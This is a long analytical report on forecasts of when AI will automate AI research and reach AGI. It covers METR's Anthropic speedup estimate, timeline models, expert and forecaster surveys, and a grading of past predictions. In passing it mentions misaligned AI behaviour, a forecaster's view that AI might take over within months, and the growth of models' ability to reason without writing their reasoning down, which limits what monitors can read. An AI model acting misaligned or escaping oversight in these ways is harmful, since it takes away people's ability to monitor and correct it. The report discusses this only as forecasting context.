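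The biggest single reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implied a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. According to Lifland and colleagues, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had, three months earlier, put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

Such a surprise could mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reporting a speedup of 1.7 or more if the true speedup were that large, and a 10% chance if it were smaller. Someone who fully trusted the model's 4% probability of such a speedup would then raise it to only 20% after seeing the report. Lifland and colleagues concluded instead that their model had been too slow, although they couldn't establish which part of it was wrong.

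They also tried several simpler methods.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing amount of uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software improvement feeds on itself | Some time in 2027 |
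| Extend staff's own reports of uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last result is later if the runs must also match a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026. In a similar rough calculation, Cotra finds that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on roughly one year of data from one company, Anthropic. An unusual year there would shift their forecasts together. But the straight-line method forecasts SAR in 2027 even if progress continues at its recent pace without speeding up further.

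### A simpler model

In February 2026, Kwa built a model with eight parameters, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The AI Futures Model has 33, and he was concerned that one of them, which controls whether time-horizon growth is superexponential, could move that model's date for AC from 2028 to 2049.

Kwa's model leaves out time horizons and follows two quantities, software efficiency *S* and the share of AI research that AI can automate, *f*:

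rate of growth of *S* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α · *C*^ζ · *S*^(1−β)

log(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = *v* · log(*CS*/*E*)

*L* is human labour and *C* is computing power. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so if AI automates 90% of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. The exponent α sets how much extra labour helps, ζ sets how much extra computing power helps, and β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. *CS* is effective compute, *E* is the level of effective compute at which AI can automate half the work, and *v* sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

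A rough calculation with the middle of Kwa's ranges shows where the date comes from. If AI could automate about 37.5% of the work in January 2026 and 1/*v* is about 2.85, reaching 99% requires about two million times as much effective compute. Effective compute was growing 13-fold a year, because software was improving fivefold and computing power was growing 2.6-fold. At that rate, reaching 99% takes 5.7 years, or until autumn 2031. The full model gives a median date in 2032 after allowing for the speedup from automation, slower growth in computing power from about 2029 and ideas becoming harder to find.

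In this model, software improvement can't keep accelerating by itself. Once AI does most of the work, the equivalent of *r* is α*v*/β, which never exceeds about 0.8 within Kwa's ranges. Automation still reaches 99% because computing power keeps growing. Near-complete automation therefore doesn't depend on an explosive feedback loop, though one would bring the date forward.

Kwa deliberately makes conservative assumptions, including that AI never automates the last fraction of the work and has no separate superhuman research judgement. He expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. His own model gives a later date only if automation is slow and difficulty also rises steeply. However, his parameters are mostly educated guesses, and he made the forecast nine months before METR's findings about Anthropic.

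### The companies' dates

OpenAI has the most specific target. According to The Information, Pachocki predicted in an autumn 2025 livestream that AI would work at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and do more advanced research by March 2028. OpenAI says it has met the first goal, by its own measurements, and is making strong progress towards the second.

The March 2028 goal is easier than SAR because the automated researcher OpenAI describes would work under human supervision, and people could still choose the research directions. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and might slow down or stop. It has already paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki hopes for a slowdown.

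Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", a much broader milestone, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction but finds it imprecise and unlikely to come true. These dates are useful evidence because the companies can see unreleased models. But they are hard to separate from goals, because a company that announces a date then directs staff and computing power towards meeting it.

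In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an outside researcher gives a later forecast, putting the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%, up from about 15%. *ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers*, a summary of the post, gives a median forecast of early 2031 for when AI will match human researchers at AI research. The researcher was impressed by AI's progress on very large software tasks whose results are easy to check, but thinks that not much of today's AI research is straightforwardly of that kind. The forecast dates from earlier in 2026, so it may have changed since.

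### Would computing power hold it back?

An AI company can run as many copies of its automated researchers as its computing allows, but their experiments need computing too. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that extra computing for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. If that computing had grown to twice its trend level, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast even with no change in AI's contribution. The estimated 1.7-fold speedup and the forecasts based on it would then be too high.

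Tadepalli also questions how much AI helps each researcher. If AI made researchers seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its computing for experiments to losing its best models, and he doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's computing they would give up to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30%. With Tadepalli's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing, that makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast (0.7^(−0.45/0.55)) and overall progress only 10–12% faster.

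That survey leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, so it understates the total benefit of AI. But GPT-5.2 dates from shortly after METR's starting point of October 2025, so the survey's question is a reasonable check on the *recent* acceleration. OpenAI's researchers may also benefit less than Anthropic's.

The AI Futures Model already includes a limit on experiments. Its forecasters argue that better judgement gets more out of each experiment, and that a company with abundant AI labour can switch to research that needs less computing. In Kwa's model, the relative importance of labour and computing has little effect on the predicted date, because both grow quickly. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though a limit could still appear later.

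### Harder ideas and untrained judgement

The AI Futures Project has already revised its forecast once to account for the difficulty of finding new ideas. Its *AI 2027* model implicitly assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would also grow twice as fast for ever. Correcting this mistake, together with lowering estimates of how much AI helps before it can fully automate coding, moved the forecast for a superhuman coder about two years later.

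Both current models assume that research gets harder over time. In Kwa's model, even setting the difficulty parameter β to 0.9, near the top of his range, delays 99% automation only to 2034. Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic. That is reassuring for the near term, but the easy ideas could run out much faster once AI makes research many times quicker.

Research judgement may be the hardest part to automate. It's hard to reward in training because finding out whether a research direction was wise may take months and a lot of computing. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" at research judgement. Those tasks had checkable answers, so they may not test the kind of judgement that is hardest to train. Halstead thinks that poor reasoning about evidence, or misaligned behaviour, could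 become the bottleneck even for AC.

Tadepalli adds that automating AI research might not quickly produce AI that beats experts in other fields. An AI can learn to run machine-learning experiments inside the company that built it, but learning medicine or diplomacy may require data available only outside the company. This objection counts against the forecast that AI able to automate all white-collar work might follow before 2028, but it doesn't affect the SAR forecast.

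Google's recent progress is another reason for doubt. The company reported no significant end-to-end acceleration from AI, yet its newest models have largely caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Tadepalli argues that Google should have fallen further behind if AI assistance were already decisive, though he accepts that its rivals may still have better unreleased models.

### Forecasting from redacted evidence

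The November forecasts depend heavily on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't check it. The 1.7-fold speedup also combines two uncertain judgements by METR about how much faster progress has become and how much of the increase is due to AI.

If AI caused 80% of the increase in the pace of progress, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for overall progress implies that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 to 2.1. If the pace has doubled but AI caused only half of the increase, the factor is 1.3. Lifland and colleagues published their modelling quickly because they thought the subject urgent. They acknowledge that it may contain errors, but think it very unlikely that any would overturn their main conclusions. Outsiders can test that confidence without seeing the redacted material by checking whether published models keep improving at the faster pace through the first half of 2027.

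## What do surveys of experts and forecasters predict?

Surveys of experts give much later dates than the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In the largest survey of AI researchers, from 2023, the combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. In spring 2026, the experts on the LEAP panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. Older answers and different definitions explain part of the gap. The researchers' dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded.

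### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors from top AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. It mainly asks when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning that machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. It separately asks about the full automation of labour, meaning that machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption.

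| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2016 dates come from Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, and the later ones from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). AI Impacts noted that the HLMI date moved by only about a year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved by 13 years in little more than a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys, which probably explains much of this later change. About 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI.

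AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". But according to Todd, the median forecast for AI solving an unsolved maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven worth $1 million each) was still about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

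Slow publication makes these surveys look more current than they are. The survey with the 2047 date appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the researchers it surveyed had answered in October 2023, before the first reasoning models. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues cited the journal article and called the survey the most recent large one.

### From individual answers to one curve

AI Impacts asks each respondent for three points on a curve showing how likely HLMI is by each future year, because few people could draw the whole curve. Some respondents say how many years it will take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Others give the chance at three fixed times, such as 10 and 20 years ahead. The analysts then fit a gamma curve to each person's three answers. This curve rises smoothly from zero towards 100%, and the answers determine how quickly.

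To combine the curves, they average the probabilities for each year:

*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + ... + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

*F*₁(*t*) is the first respondent's probability that HLMI will exist within *t* years, *n* is the number of respondents, and *F*(*t*) is the combined probability. The published date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%.

Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 35% and 10%, which averages 45%. For 2050 they say 96%, 50% and 19%, which averages 55%. The average therefore reaches 50% in about 2045, although the middle researcher's forecast doesn't reach 50% until 2050. Similarly, a survey result of 2047 means that the average probability reaches 50% in that year, not that half the researchers expect HLMI by then.

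Respondents also disagree widely, which the average doesn't show. Grace (2022) plotted the individual curves from the 2022 survey and found that, for almost any combination of date and probability, at least one respondent roughly agreed with it. Even the combined curve is wide: in the 2023 survey, it gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

AI Impacts' 2024 reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends reporting two points on the probability curve instead of one. It summarises experts' forecasts as a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. These dates are so late because they combine answers about tasks with answers about occupations. The answers about tasks alone gave a 50% chance by 2047.

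### Tasks or occupations?

In 2023, the 50% date was 2047 when the question was about tasks (HLMI) and 2116, 69 years later, when it was about occupations (full automation of labour). The later date for occupations makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so full automation of labour should become possible no later than HLMI.

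Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether the respondents really expect such capable machines to exist for generations without much happening. Slow adoption could explain a delay, but it should not have affected their answers, because AI Impacts told them to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment.

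The order of the questions may have affected the answers. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last that machines could do. Someone who has just thought about a job that is hard to automate may give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general.

Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. According to Grace, respondents to the 2022 survey who were asked for years put HLMI 29 years away (2051), while those asked for probabilities put it 46 years away (2068).

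These results suggest that many respondents don't have a settled date in mind and work one out when asked. Expertise in machine learning may not help much, since designing better training methods doesn't require predicting what AI will do in the 2040s. Other answers in the survey look steadier. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that four differently worded questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction had median answers of 5% in three cases and 10% in the fourth. But this agreement is weak evidence of firm beliefs, because people may often write 5% for anything they consider unlikely but possible.

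Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts keeps the wording nearly the same. If the wording always makes the predicted dates about 20 years later, the difference between two surveys is unaffected. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier, which is good evidence that researchers' expectations changed. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for occupations moved almost 30 years later, but the date for tasks hardly moved.

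### The LEAP panel

The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel include AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. The institute surveyed the whole panel for its eighth wave of questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026. AGI here means an affordable commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work.

The panellists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The panellists then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does. The experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

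The probabilities in the second answer have to be multiplied by 0.8, because they leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. So 2050 is not the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, though it is easy to misread it that way.

| | By 2039 | By 2050 | By 2065 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives before 2100 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Overall | 20% | 40% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the published median. The 2057 date is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers and may not match any one expert's view.

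The Forecasting Research Institute's panel now expects AI to have a slightly larger effect on society than it did before. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how large that effect would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale on which electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, which is equivalent to one in five experts moving up a whole level. The public's average rose by only 0.07. These figures can't be converted into years, but they suggest that nine months of rapid progress changed people's views only modestly.

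Experts' forecasts also varied widely around the medians. In the panel's first results, as reported by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up half of the sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10%. The same two groups gave probabilities of 81% and 30% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

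Critics, including the blogger titotal, objected to the institute's summary of one of these early results. The institute had described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of the panel would say that each best matched reality. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23% of the panel, but the original summary presented this as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen.

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance of happening. The expert expects 60% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 15% to say it happened even if it doesn't. The expert's answer should then be 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 15%, or 19.5%, almost twice the probability of rapid progress. The answer can also understate the probability, because an expert certain of rapid progress would answer 60%.

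The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism and now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question doesn't have this problem, because experts gave the probability that more than half the panel will agree.

### Forecasting websites

Metaculus is a public forecasting website that combines its users' predictions and gives recent ones more weight. It has long-running questions about a "weak" and a "strong" version of AGI. The strong version requires a single system to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, score highly on specified exam and programming questions, and pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person.

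Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026, Metaculus estimates had fallen from about 50 years to about five years from 2025, or roughly 2030, even for versions that include robotics. They put the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on computing power in the 2030s.

Metaculus users expect AGI about twenty years earlier than LEAP's experts do, each under their own definition, although only the Metaculus definition requires a system to build a model car. One reason is that passing a few fixed tests, as Metaculus requires, is easier than outperforming strong professionals in every desk job, as LEAP requires. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, so people who follow AI closely are probably overrepresented.

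### Why the dates are decades apart

AI company leaders expect human-level AI much sooner, between 2026 and 2029, according to a comparison from LEAP's first results relayed by Wladawsky-Berger. Different definitions explain part of the gap. A Superhuman AI Researcher needs to excel at only one occupation, so someone could expect it in 2027 and LEAP's AGI in the late 2030s without contradiction. HLMI is even harder to achieve because it includes manual work.

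But different definitions don't fully explain why the forecasts disagree. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. That milestone is close to LEAP's definition of AGI, and stricter in one respect, because the AI must beat top experts. Yet LEAP's experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. LEAP also requires AGI to be on sale, affordable and recognised by the panel, which might add a few years but probably not more than a decade. Sarma and colleagues likewise report that people who share definitions, training and data still reach very different conclusions.

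Forecasts also differ depending on who is asked. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with staff at Anthropic, which published the research. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

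Some of this difference reflects experience. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of the public said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. The staff do work that suits AI well and may have access to stronger models. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and its staff benefit financially if investors share that expectation. These reasons for caution also apply to the companies' leaders.

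Forecasters also disagree about how far to extend recent trends, as their answers to LEAP's questions about METR's time horizon show. When the spring survey opened, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Experts gave a 50% chance that it would reach eight hours by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037.

The horizon would have to double 2.4 times to grow from 1.5 hours to eight. At the slow pace of one doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. At the pace METR measured from 2023, one doubling every 131 days, it would reach eight hours in March 2027. It would take until mid-2030 if it doubled only about every 21 months.

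The experts' short-term forecast was much closer to the trend. Their median for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Together, the two medians suggest that experts extended the old trend for a few months and then expected a sharp slowdown. There may be good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on computing power, but the forecast of AGI in 2050 partly depends on it. Superforecasters expected less of a slowdown on this measure, yet their AGI date was only three years earlier, so most of their caution must be about the steps between long software tasks and AGI.

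The forecasts date from different times. LEAP's survey closed almost six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several prominent forecasters revised their views soon afterwards. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said that AI was on course for very rapid progress and might take over within six to twelve months. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, now expects superintelligence by 2030. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive in 2027.

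Such examples can't show how much experts' views have changed overall, because people who change their minds dramatically attract more attention than people who don't. Mowshowitz also lists many sceptics. LEAP can better measure the change, since the same people can answer its AGI question again.

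## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

Most of the recent forecasts underestimated AI's progress, and those about mathematics did so by the widest margin. Some forecasts overestimated progress in coding, and others expected AI to disrupt the job market too soon. In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

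### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members, forecasting a best score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

A change to the test may explain part of that jump. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Those errors may have held down scores on the old version, but models had already passed Todd's 2026 forecast on that version a year early.

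Forecasters also missed AI's success in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The participants had expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world had by 2024, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

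The largest miss came from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, in which AI researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture (Johnson, 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*). AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem that September, about 28 years before the median date, although formal validation could take several years. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem.

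Whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis settles a forecast depends on the forecast's wording. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result, so this proof doesn't count. The median forecast on that question was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters.

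The LEAP panel's question also allowed for substantial help from AI, so the Riemann proof does count. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave this a 60% chance of happening by 2040. The experts were right that it was more likely than not, but they probably didn't expect it so soon, because 60% over 15 years is only about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year.

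### Coding and time horizons

In spring 2026, when the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the LEAP panel's experts forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. That was above the public's forecast and close to the experts', with more than seven months left in the year. Todd had forecast six hours.

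Cotra's January 2026 forecast that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year has so far held up better than the guess of more than 100 hours that replaced it in March. METR's November figure was 27 hours, and even the top of ErnestScribbler's range for it is 62, though the year isn't quite over. Cotra had calculated that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up. She revised her forecast after Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time.

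Another forecast concerned how well models perform without writing out their reasoning, which matters for safety because people can't read reasoning that is never written down. *Think Fast* predicted that the 50% time horizon without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026. This estimate is rough. Astra had nearly saturated the tests, so the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of long tasks and assumed it would fail them all. Without these, the estimate was two and a half hours. Even the bottom of the paper's wider range, 8 minutes, is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

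Some forecasts overestimated how fast AI coding ability would improve. Greenblatt (2025) recalls in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that month, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later.

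*AI 2027* also overestimated progress on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Meserole cited to Congress a projection of 87% for early 2026. This looked too high in January, when leading models had made only about two-thirds of the predicted gain in log-odds, but it was too low by April, when Mythos scored 93%. Meserole called the projection "largely on point", partly because of Mythos's score.

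### The 2025 forecasting survey

Between November 2024 and January 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some experience with AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
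|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = expert reference solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

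The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks, but their forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. Some had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24% on FrontierMath when the previous best was 2%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that this score already exceeded the median forecast of those who had answered before the announcement. The early respondents therefore expected much slower progress than occurred, and the later ones made the overall median look accurate.

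### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project grades its own scenario, *AI 2027*, by pace, where 100% means that events are happening as fast as the scenario described and 50% means half as fast. For example, the scenario was published in April 2025 and had a company reach a value of $500 billion two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so the pace on that measure was roughly a third.

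*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion, but SWE-bench scores and the speedup of AI research were behind. By August, Lifland and colleagues put overall progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace.

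Some of that improvement may come from the grading. In August the forecasters removed older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the clearest misses. The February grade also depended on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, whereas the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The time-horizon forecast was especially hard to grade because the graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error and rose faster than the forecasters' model. Critics who judged the forecast by the graph and forecasters who judged it by the model could both defend their verdicts. A reader in tdo's LessWrong thread noted that the graph showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes in August. By February 2026, progress was at 66% of the pace on the graph but 104% of the pace in a central run of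 the model.

The scenario's story has a mixed record too. Lifland and colleagues think its early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", was close to what happened. But they see no sign that China's government has brought the country's AI projects together, as it does in the mid-2026 chapter. They also judge that OpenAI and Anthropic haven't reached the level of security the scenario described.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that the 1.7-fold speedup from AI in METR's November assessment of Anthropic is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, the speedup of AI research had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. Either the speedup grew remarkably fast in those months or at least one of the two estimates is wrong, which is plausible because both depend heavily on judgement.

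### Revenue, jobs and company leaders

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI companies' revenue. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* forecast $38 billion a year for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of the year may be too high.

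Predictions of wide social effects have been less accurate. Some respondents to the 2025 survey expected public concern about AI to surge, partly because of job losses, but Epoch AI found that this hadn't really happened by the end of the year. Todd likewise sees no large effect on economic output or employment as of October 2026, which matches what most forecasters had expected.

But cautious forecasts about the AI market have also been wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, predicted that investment in humanoid robots would decline in 2025, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion.

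Company leaders' short-term predictions were somewhat too early but still informative. Todd found that events they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

### How scoring can mislead

Todd credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with predicting in July 2025 the progress AI would make in mathematics. At the time, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but successful forecasts are easy to find after the event, so one success is weak evidence of skill unless someone also counts his failures.

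Benchmark scores can also rise because developers work on them directly. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise their company's SWE-bench score. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and has access to the problems and solutions, apart from 50 that Epoch AI held back. If a company optimises for a test, a forecaster may judge the underlying ability correctly and still underestimate the score. But optimisation doesn't guarantee a high score, and several people in the 2025 survey overestimated the SWE-bench result because they expected optimisation to produce a high one.

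Another common mistake is to confuse the most likely date with the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and the forecaster sees an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027. *AI 2027* described something close to its authors' most likely course of events. In January 2026 they said they had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*.

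Finally, ten questions about AI may provide only one or two independent tests of forecasting accuracy. Better reasoning models raised scores in mathematics and coding, lengthened time horizons and increased revenue at about the same time. If five questions were independent and each forecast was equally likely to be too slow or too fast, all five would be too slow about 3% of the time, compared with half the time if a single cause drove all five.

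### Did the recent trend beat the average?

Todd says his early forecasts were too slow largely because he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. He often forecast a point halfway between that trend and the older one, but progress stayed on the faster trend.

The 80% horizon supports his explanation. The LEAP experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours matched the old seven-month doubling time, and Mythos almost reached that figure within weeks. Extending the trend since 2023 would have given a forecast of 5.8 hours.

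The evidence from the 50% horizon is less clear. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. Extending each of METR's January trends for a year gives three very different forecasts.

| Trend | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

METR's figure of 27 hours lies between the first two, and Cotra's compromise of 24 was closer than any of the three. But this is a weak test, because METR changed its tasks during the year. The doubling time is more reliable, and the latest estimate, about 110 days, is much closer to the recent trends than to the old one. The record supports extending the recent trend, though not necessarily the steepest estimate of it.

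Forecasts of a slowdown have not been accurate so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. METR's November figures still imply tenfold growth a year, but the forecast also covers 2027 and could still prove correct.

In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the formula. This result covers only 38 questions, many of them about energy and weapons. The formula did well partly because many of the quantities changed slowly, so it would be less reliable when a trend changes.

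### From 18 months to ten years

A forecaster who was right about the past 18 months may still be badly wrong about the next ten years. Suppose one person thinks time horizons double every four months and another thinks they double every seven. After 18 months their forecasts differ by a factor of 3.8, which isn't much more than the uncertainty in the measurements, so the results can hardly show which of them is right. After ten years the forecasts differ by a factor of more than 7,000.

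Longer forecasts also depend on questions that short ones don't test, such as whether high benchmark scores mean that AI can do most jobs. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks, including risks from AI.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a probability of 1% and experts 9%.

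## Will the measured rates of progress continue?

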